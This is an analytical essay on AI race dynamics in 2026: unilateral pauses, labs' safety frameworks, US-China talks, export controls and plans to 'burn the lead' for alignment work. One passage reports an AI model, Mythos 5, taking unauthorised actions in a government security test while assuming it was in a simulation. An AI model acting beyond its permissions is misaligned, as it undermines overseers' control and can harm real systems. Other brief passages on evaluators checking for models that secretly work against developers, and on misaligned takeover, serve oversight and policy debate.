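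The arrangement also weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and had tested four by April 1961, which gave Soviet officials a grievance. A crisis over Berlin followed that summer.

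The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note warning that resuming tests would help the Americans more than the Soviets, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him. The government announced its decision at the end of August, began testing on 1 September, and had carried out more than 50 tests by early November. One, at about 50 megatons, was the largest explosion anyone has ever produced.

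The United States resumed underground nuclear tests within two weeks of the Soviet Union's return to testing in September 1961, but didn't begin a new series in the atmosphere until late April 1962. That delay of nearly eight months was the clearest disadvantage of having held back. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

The Soviet Union exploited the nuclear testing moratorium at the end by secretly preparing tests while the United States was unready to resume its own. But the moratorium, which was informal and had no inspectors, had lasted longer than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. The United States might have lost much less if it had kept a test series ready. An AI developer that agreed to pause would face a similar problem if its rival spent the time stockpiling chips and training data.

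### A promise Anthropic made alone

Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because its leaders feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic had not announced that it was holding back, so its competitors had no public example of restraint to follow. The delay gave OpenAI a head start with the public, though nobody can say how large a head start Anthropic would have had without it.

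In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Competitors copied the format. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone in February 2026. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest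 safeguards by itself.

Anthropic kept a weaker commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This partly makes sense, because a developer with a large lead loses less by waiting. But Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and the commitment is least likely to apply in a close race, when developers are most tempted to take risks.

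Anthropic's original promise to stop lasted about 29 months, and the company never announced a halt under it. The case therefore shows how competitors respond to a promise to stop, which is easier to copy than an actual stop.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the center accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the statement's organisers cite the February decision as evidence. Anthropic defends staying in the race with the argument it made in February, that its absence would leave the frontier to less careful companies. Amodei also says the company would stop if it decided AI couldn't be built safely.

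Anthropic assumes its competitors would go just as fast without it. Its critics can reply that each strong Anthropic model gives the others a reason to hurry, so Anthropic helps create the race it cites as its reason for not stopping. If so, the February argument justifies keeping up with competitors but not moving ahead of them.

### Safeguards that depend on a competitor

Anthropic's promise had an exception even before 2026. In the 2024 version of its policy, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

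OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes it as a way to "lower the bar if a rival ships first". OpenAI promised that before using the clause it would confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its decision to adopt the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

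A single company can reasonably relax its safeguards when a competitor's model already offers anyone the same dangerous help, since withholding that help would prevent little harm. But when several companies have clauses that allow this, one careless release can let all of them relax their safeguards. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The clauses could also encourage restraint, because a competitor would know that its own carelessness may make everyone else less careful. This works only if the competitor cares about the result. A company that doesn't believe in the danger would lose nothing it values, and might even welcome others relaxing their precautions.

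### The training pauses of summer 2026

Two companies stopped some training in the summer of 2026 after their own models had caused trouble. OpenAI described its decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at publication. It had also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

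OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost will continue, since the company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Investigators now have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. One of its models, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model kept assuming it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence it was connected to the real internet.

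Anthropic paused after OpenAI did, but each company was dealing with its own accident and would have had reason to stop even if the other had carried on. Some people in the industry also credited the employees' open letter for both pauses. Neither pause therefore shows how a company responds to a rival's restraint when it has no separate reason to hold back. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

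Still, the pauses are some evidence against the view that no company can stop alone. Anthropic had argued in February that stopping by itself would do little good, but six months later it stopped some training without an agreement. Both companies were releasing new models again by late September, so a pause of a few weeks didn't stop either from competing, though a year's pause might have.

### Support for a slowdown and what followed

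Amodei published his call to slow down on the morning of Saturday 12 September. Within nine hours the heads of three competing laboratories had supported it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI had not joined earlier calls for restraint, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

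Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, arguing that every laboratory already had the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace and could act without the others (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving control with a handful of organisations.

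The companies' later actions differ much less than these statements.

| Company | Position in September | Main public steps by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for a slowdown | Committed to embedded evaluators, adopted a 14-day wait and delayed its next main training run; signed the White House accord |
| OpenAI | Agreed and promised evaluators similar access to employees | Signed up four outside assessors with narrower access; signed the accord |
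| Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | Discussed a standards body with competitors; Google signed the accord |
| xAI | Agreed | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Opposed a coordinated slowdown | Signed the accord |

All five signed the same voluntary accord, which places no limit on speed, so Meta's signature doesn't mean Zuckerberg had changed his mind. Some of the other steps were under way before the call. The talks on a standards body grew out of a proposal Hassabis had published in July (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

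OpenAI did the most to act on a specific promise, but didn't fully keep it. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman promised.

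The publication rules support his criticism. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A competitor would learn something from such reports about whether OpenAI had really slowed down, but probably too late to respond.

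Companies' model releases showed little sign of a slowdown. Last Week in AI (2026) counted four launches by Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. These launches don't prove that the executives were insincere. Companies had trained the models before the call, and several were cheaper versions of existing ones. Altman also described pacing as going more slowly than otherwise possible, which outsiders can't see from release dates.

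Another of Anthropic's decisions is harder to reconcile with its position. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic chose not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. The model's predecessor had misbehaved in one of the institute's tests only weeks earlier.

### How Washington and Beijing reacted

American officials had rejected a pause before Amodei's essay appeared. On 8 September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The day the essay came out, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Anthropic later waited 14 days, which only partly meets that challenge.

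Some evidence from China supported Bessent's prediction. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused American organisations of "fearmongering", and White reports that China had no plans to slow its AI development. But China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned around the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, suggests that Chinese leaders probably think the greatest danger of an uncontrollable model comes from a rushed American release. They believe their own laboratories are under control. If that is right, they would welcome American restraint but see little reason to copy it.

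Chinese state television had also published two conditions for talks: the two countries should distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies. The think tank argues that the United States has already done much to meet the second condition. The Trump administration restricted the release of some American models in 2026 but exempted Chinese open-weight models from the same framework, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028.

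If China's conditions are sincere, American rules adopted without waiting for China could make an agreement easier. But the conditions could also be a way to obtain American restraint without giving anything in return. The United States could test this by offering a small, reversible limit and watching whether China's position in the talks changed.

### The September agreement and the hotline

Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round of the dialogue is in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government kept the term "AI".

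The US-China agreement doesn't oblige either country to slow down. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

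On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

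Even a well-run channel for reporting accidents wouldn't show whether a rival had stopped training, so slow detection could still keep both sides racing. But it could change what each government believes about the danger. If American officials had described the Hugging Face attack to their Chinese counterparts in detail, as the Center for American Progress recommends, they might have made the case for joint limits more convincing. However, each side controls what it reports and may keep quiet about accidents that reveal a new capability.

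### Exploiting, copying and ignoring restraint

A rival can ignore restraint, copy it, or exploit it by using the time to gain an advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union did all three over nuclear tests. The Americans ignored the Soviet offer of March 1958. Both sides held back that autumn, until the Soviet Union exploited the pause in 1961. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere if others also refrained, and within two months the two countries had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

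The later record is just as mixed. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for almost 19 months from August 1985, while the Americans kept testing. He announced another moratorium in October 1991, and about a year later Congress imposed one on the United States, despite opposition from President George H. W. Bush. The American response therefore depended on who in Washington had the power to decide.

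Including the biological weapons case, rivals exploited the other side's restraint in at most two of six episodes. Even if the episodes were independent and typical, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of exploitation would run from about 4 to 78 percent. But they involve the same two countries, and people remember them partly because they were dramatic. They can disprove the claim that rivals always exploit restraint, or that they always copy it, but they can't show how likely China or OpenAI is to do either.

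In 1958 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had both recently finished large series of nuclear tests, so they gave up less by stopping, and each could detect most of the other's important tests. The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, covered work that was easy to hide. This suggests that rivals copy restraint more readily when they give up little and can see whether the other side is complying, though six cases are too few to separate the effects of those conditions from the politics of the time.

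A rival that exploits a pause can look the same from outside as one that ignores it, because both keep working. To tell them apart, an observer has to know how fast the rival would have advanced without the pause. If the leader is six months ahead when it pauses, a rival that ignores the pause and continues at its usual speed catches up in about six months, while one that exploits the pause by hiring more researchers and buying more chips catches up sooner.

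So far, AI rivals appear to have ignored restraint more than they have exploited it. Competitors copied the format of Anthropic's policy but left themselves ways out, and Chinese officials dismissed the September call. But companies had held back so little that rivals had hardly anything to exploit. Bessent may be right that China won't pause, but the events of 2026 haven't tested his claim.

Anthropic's delay of its next main training run is closer to a real test, because it is public, puts Anthropic at a disadvantage and doesn't bind any other company. If OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model during the delay, that will show little by itself, because the company will probably have planned the release months earlier. A sudden increase in the computing power a competitor devotes to training would be much better evidence that it is exploiting the delay, and embedded evaluators are among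 the few outsiders who might see such an increase.

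## Keeping a democratic lead in AI over China

If Bessent is right that China won't pause, the United States might keep more choices open by staying ahead than by stopping. Some argue that while democracies lead in AI capabilities, no authoritarian government can set the terms on which everyone else lives with AI. Others argue that the leader can use its extra time to work on safety shortly before AI becomes too dangerous to build in a hurry, which they call "burning the lead."

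Some people want a lead over China because they fear what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI. Others want one because they fear that nobody will be able to control advanced AI, and they see the lead as a reserve to draw on. Many people hold both views, but the two eventually give opposite advice, because the lead protects against China only if it is kept and helps with control only if someone is willing to use it up.

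### Anthropic's two futures

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave two reasons for keeping a lead over China in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States to develop it first. He also thought that if Americans were comfortably ahead, they could use part of that time to work on alignment. But he believed American labs protected their secrets too poorly to stay ahead for long.

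Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) defends a democratic lead mainly as protection against authoritarian uses of AI. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It also argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

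The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and pulling further ahead. When an American company releases a much better model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world's economy runs on American AI, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate because Washington has more to offer or withhold.

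In the other scenario, the United States has done nothing more, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gains an advantage despite its slightly weaker models because it has adopted them faster in its economy and army. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across poorer countries, which gives the Chinese government influence there.

Anthropic bases its confidence on compute. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close by getting around the existing controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial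 Times* has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. They can do this because American export law covers selling chips abroad but not renting time on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it when the paper appeared.

Anthropic therefore wants more money for enforcement against smuggling, limits on remote access, and tighter rules on chipmaking machines and their maintenance. It also wants Congress to make clear that the large-scale copying it calls "distillation attacks" is illegal, and to help American companies share information about the attackers. It wants the government to promote American AI abroad so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

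The two futures differ only in what Washington does about China. Neither includes an agreement to slow down or a leader that loses control of its own models. The paper argues that a close race would push companies to skip safety work, but it doesn't say how much of the lead a safer leader should give up. Four months later, Amodei asked for an extra year or two for alignment. That would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead his company hoped to secure, and it is longer than the lead the United States seems to have now.

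### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts measure the lead in test scores, months and computing power. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against expecting a durable lead, using figures from a ranking based on users' votes. Two more recent comparisons are ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which reports an estimate by Bloomberg's research arm, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

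| Date | Estimated American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 9.3 percent | Abiri |
| February 2025 | 1.7 percent | Abiri |
| Average over the year to mid-2026 | 10 to 15 percent | ChinaTechNews |
| May 2026 | 9 percent | ChinaTechNews |
| May 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | 6 percent | ChinaTechNews |
| August 2026 | 4 to 8 months | AI Futures Project |
| October 2026 | About 3 percent | China Daily |

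The percentages don't form a single series, since a 1.7 percent lead in users' votes and a 10 percent lead on a harder set of tasks can both be accurate in the same year. The percentages also shrink as models approach a test's maximum score. If the leader scores 90 out of 100 and the follower 87, they are about 3 percent apart, but the follower gets 30 percent more questions wrong.

Estimates of the lead in months depend on which models people compare. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate that covers only models anyone can download. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, told a House committee in written testimony that the best Chinese models lag by "several months or more". Public rankings leave out models that American companies keep to themselves, so they probably understate the lead at the frontier. Each month of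 lead matters more when progress is faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate.

Compute gives a much larger figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage. That sounds like many years, but a rough calculation suggests less than one. If a follower's compute quadruples each year, as in Gan's scenario, and better methods keep making it go three times as far, its effective resources grow twelvefold a year, and it makes up a tenfold deficit in

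ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

or about 11 months. If its compute doesn't grow at all, it needs about 25 months. Both figures assume that it learns of every improvement in methods. Chinese companies' smuggled and rented chips shorten the wait further, and comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's doesn't count them.

None of these measures shows a lead of even a year in models. The China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

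### The case against export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Nvidia, which lost the most business, opposes the policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50. He argues that Chinese companies denied American chips will buy Huawei's instead, giving Huawei the money and customers it needs to catch up. Huang wants developers everywhere, including in China, to depend on American chips and software. President Trump moved partway towards this view in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

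Anthropic replies that China began pursuing self-sufficiency in chips years before the controls, and that Chinese executives describe the shortage of compute as their biggest constraint. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell the chips and Anthropic competes with the laboratories that would buy them.

Critics can also point to Abiri's observation that Chinese models drew nearly level by early 2025 even though American companies had about ten times the compute. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggling, rented chips and copying, which would mean the controls are too weak rather than mistaken. Its explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, because supporters of the controls could take a wide gap as evidence that they work and a narrow one as evidence that they have loopholes. A fairer test would be to close one loophole, such as rented chips, and see whether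 the companies that relied on it fall behind.

Each side also makes an option-value argument. A government can lift an export ban later but can't take back chips it has allowed companies to sell. But Chinese customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may never return to Nvidia, so a ban could permanently remove some American influence. Losing control of the chips seems more serious over the next few years, when the chips may determine who reaches dangerous capabilities first, but losing influence matters more to anyone who expects the competition to last decades.

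The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American campaign risks a conflict and blocks progress towards a global safety framework. Chinese officials have agreed to talk about AI while the controls were in force, so the controls haven't prevented negotiation. But they may have made Chinese officials more suspicious.

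### What followers copy

Followers can learn from a leader by distillation, by stealing its models or code, and by reading what it publishes. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese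 developers called it one factor among several.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies if they depend heavily on American progress. *AI 2040*'s plan for a careful company extends this argument. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises the plan, describes a situation in which leaked models and methods drive most Chinese progress. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage without them, while barely weakening their position.

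A simple model shows how much depends on the word "most". Measure the lead in months of the leader's normal progress. Suppose the follower has some speed of its own and gains extra speed in proportion to the lead, because a larger lead leaves more to copy. The lead stays constant when

leader's speed = follower's own speed + c × lead

where c is how readily the follower copies. The table starts from a steady lead of six months.

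| Follower's own speed | Time to catch up if the leader halts | If the leader slows to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the leader's | 12 months | The lead settles at 3 months |
| Half the leader's | 8 months | The lead settles at about 1 month |
| The same as the leader's | 6 months | The lead disappears after 15 months |

The first row fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. A follower in that position still closes the gap, because it keeps copying until nothing is left to copy and only then slows to its own pace. The argument from dependence is therefore a good reason to think a moderate slowdown would give up little of the lead, but it doesn't show the same for a long halt.

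Racing also benefits the leader less when the follower depends on its progress. Suppose the follower alone would move at a fifth of the leader's speed. If the leader goes 20 percent faster, the follower ends up going 20 percent faster too, and its lag at each milestone grows only from six months to six and a quarter. The extra speed does little except bring dangerous capabilities forward for both.

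Evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese companies are less dependent than that. ChinaTechNews reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. A company would struggle to do that by copying alone. Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). If Chinese laboratories automate their research, they will progress faster, and American restraint will slow them much less.

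### Burning the lead

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of the lead as a reserve. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies, employees and countries should stop immediately whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause but wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can. When superintelligence is close, they pause together, use their joint lead to work on alignment, and release a system they hope is safe just before less careful companies overtake them. They pause this late because more advanced AI can do more alignment research.

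The alignment roadmap defines the stopping point more precisely. By default, the leader stops when its AI could take over both AI research and safety research if it were aligned. The leader then works on making the AI trustworthy, and saves a little of its lead so that the AI isn't rushed once it takes charge. The plan assumes that the leader is responsible and between one and twelve months ahead. The roadmap's summary calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome".

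How much a lead can reduce the risk depends on who holds it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a single leading company a lead of two to nine months and a determined American government one to three years. If all compute went to safety and the risk fell at the rate in Gan's scenario, two months would reduce it by a factor of about 1.6, nine months by about 8, and two years by almost 300.

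A national lead over China doesn't keep an American company that pauses AI development from being overtaken by an American competitor. To use that lead for a pause, American companies would have to stop together, and probably only the government could make them.

The hardest question for Plan C is whether anyone who gained a lead would use it to work on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a company develops AI at a normal pace. Racing to build a lead raises the chance to 35 percent, but stopping to use that lead for safety work then lowers it to 20 percent. Racing reduces the overall risk only if the chance that the company will stop is above one in three. If the chance is lower than that, the company has increased the risk to gain an option it probably won't use.

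Several pressures make stopping unlikely. One estimate in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts the compute agreements Anthropic entered in the eleven months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion, and investors who have paid for speed will resist a pause when the advantage is greatest. Geoffrey Irving observes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. He is discussing pauses that depend on others pausing too, but the point applies at least as well to Plan C, whose leader must recognise the right moment to stop from test results that experts will dispute. He would rather see a company stop early, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows.

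Politicians often cite the lead as a reason not to sacrifice anything for safety. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". But Astral Codex Ten estimates that the main safety demands, excluding a pause, would reduce the American lead by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, so a tenfold lead in compute would become about 9.8-fold. On these figures, opposing ordinary safety rules because of China makes little sense, and a single decision about chip exports could affect the lead far more.

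Racing also leaves less time for safety work before the final pause begins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research. Alexander's best answer is that the leader regains this time during the pause, when AI can contribute more to the research. That holds if the date when the rival catches up is fixed, but if a faster leader also speeds up its rivals, some of the time is lost.

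Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects to the plan for a different reason. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it is functionally the same as an open bid for American dominance, because in both plans people who believe they are the good ones accelerate to stay ahead of everyone else. He judges it by a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would be good if everyone did the same. Chinese companies could follow Plan C too, and if both sides raced to build a reserve, neither would have one.

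The plans differ in their final months, when one leader stops and the other carries on. Until then, a rival can't tell them apart and has to prepare for the worse one. They may also converge again after the pause. The roadmap lists four ways a successful leader might prevent others from building a dangerous system: giving them its alignment methods, outracing them, having governments restrict them, or sabotaging them. Sharing the methods would leave others the most choice, but it works only if using them takes so little extra time and effort that companies in a hurry don't skip them.

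Alexander's strongest argument is that none of this matters if a global pause is available, and that without one, two months of alignment work may be better than none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world needs a fallback, but he expects reasonable calls for companies to stop would, on balance, also help Plan C. It would be much easier to believe that a company would use up its lead if it had already stopped some training, let in outside evaluators and agreed on a trigger than if it had only made a promise.

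### Whether a lead helps cooperation

Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. That fits Alexander's point in *Introducing Plan A* that an enforced tie favours the country behind. But a government that values its lead as protection will be reluctant to give it up in a deal.

Talks progressed in the autumn of 2026, just as the reported gap fell to its lowest level. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, jacquesthibs reports. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The published commitments are vague, and *Qiushi* didn't call for slowing down, but these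 developments still count against the claim that China will engage only from clear weakness. *Who Can Say No?* cites a precedent that also counts against it: Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to let inspectors onto each other's missile sites, when their nuclear arsenals were roughly equal.

Americans may also misjudge what China is racing towards. Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices and are not trying to reach AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that talk of a race may misrepresent Chinese priorities, and that it helps people who want government contracts or looser rules. Samm Sacks told the publication, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Chinese companies' plans for self-training models make this argument less reassuring than it was a year or two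 ago. Even so, a government that wants AI in every factory calls for a different response from one that wants to be first to superintelligence, and an American sprint could push China towards the second goal.

### Whose choices the lead protects

The phrase "democratic lead" suggests a larger group than the one that would hold the lead. In Anthropic's preferred future, every frontier company is American. Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies make essential parts of the hardware, but their governments would depend on American decisions about the models. As under Plan A, people in most other countries would have no vote on those decisions, and most Americans would have only an indirect say in what a few companies did.

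Anthropic's supporters can reply that somebody will lead, and that people without a vote are safer when the leader has courts, a free press and elections. This reply is strong if the alternative is a Chinese lead, but weaker if it is an agreement that gives more countries a say. It also depends on the leading country remaining democratic. AI that lets a government do without human enforcers would remove a limit on the American government's power as well as the Chinese government's, so a commanding lead would not protect anyone's choices for long without legal limits at home.

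### If there is no finish line, and if there is one

Anthropic objects to calling the competition a race, because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* similarly describes a contest in which relative position matters and either side can reverse a loss. On this view, falling behind for a year would not permanently remove a country's options, so it is hard to justify taking a serious risk of catastrophe to avoid it. The United States could also never safely give up its lead, because it would always need one in later years.

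A lead in AI could still matter a great deal even if the competition has no endpoint. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. If the two economies started out equal, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. A long contest can therefore produce something close to a decisive advantage, though the country behind would have years to respond.

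If recursive self-improvement does create a finish line, the case for hurrying becomes much stronger, but hurrying also becomes much more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the hope of a decisive advantage could drive even responsible developers to cut corners. The prospect of such an advantage would also give the other side a reason to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance will sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction and think states can use it to deter one another. Katzke and Futerman count the same danger among their reasons not to race at all.

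*Please don't win the AI race* asks Americans to imagine that China is far ahead in AI and refuses to discuss it, and that Congress realises the United States might win a war today but would certainly lose one after China had superintelligence. Many Americans who regard their own country's lead as defensive would then be tempted to attack, and Chinese leaders may reason the same way.

One reply is that attacking a nuclear power would be extremely risky, and that a government unsure how close its rival is to superintelligence would probably wait. Sabotage would also be difficult if the rival had spread its chips over many sites. Chinese leaders may not believe that superintelligence is coming soon, which would give them little reason to attack. But a leading country that relied on their disbelief would have to hide its progress, making any agreement harder to verify. It would also be vulnerable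 if they changed their minds late.

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, and it might, once the advantage existed and everyone could see it. The dangerous period comes earlier, when a rival can see the advantage coming and can still act to prevent it. A lead of a few months is probably too small and uncertain to provoke an attack, but a growing lead of two years, held by a country whose AI has begun to improve itself, might provoke one. The United States was in a similar position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them.

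## The US nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, a democracy was the only country with the most destructive weapon ever made, and its main rival was an authoritarian state. That lead was two to four times as long as the 12 to 24 months supporters of a democratic lead in AI hope for. If a large lead in a decisive technology keeps options open for its holder, or for everyone, then what the United States could do between 1945 and 1949 should show some sign of it.

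### A lead of nine bombs

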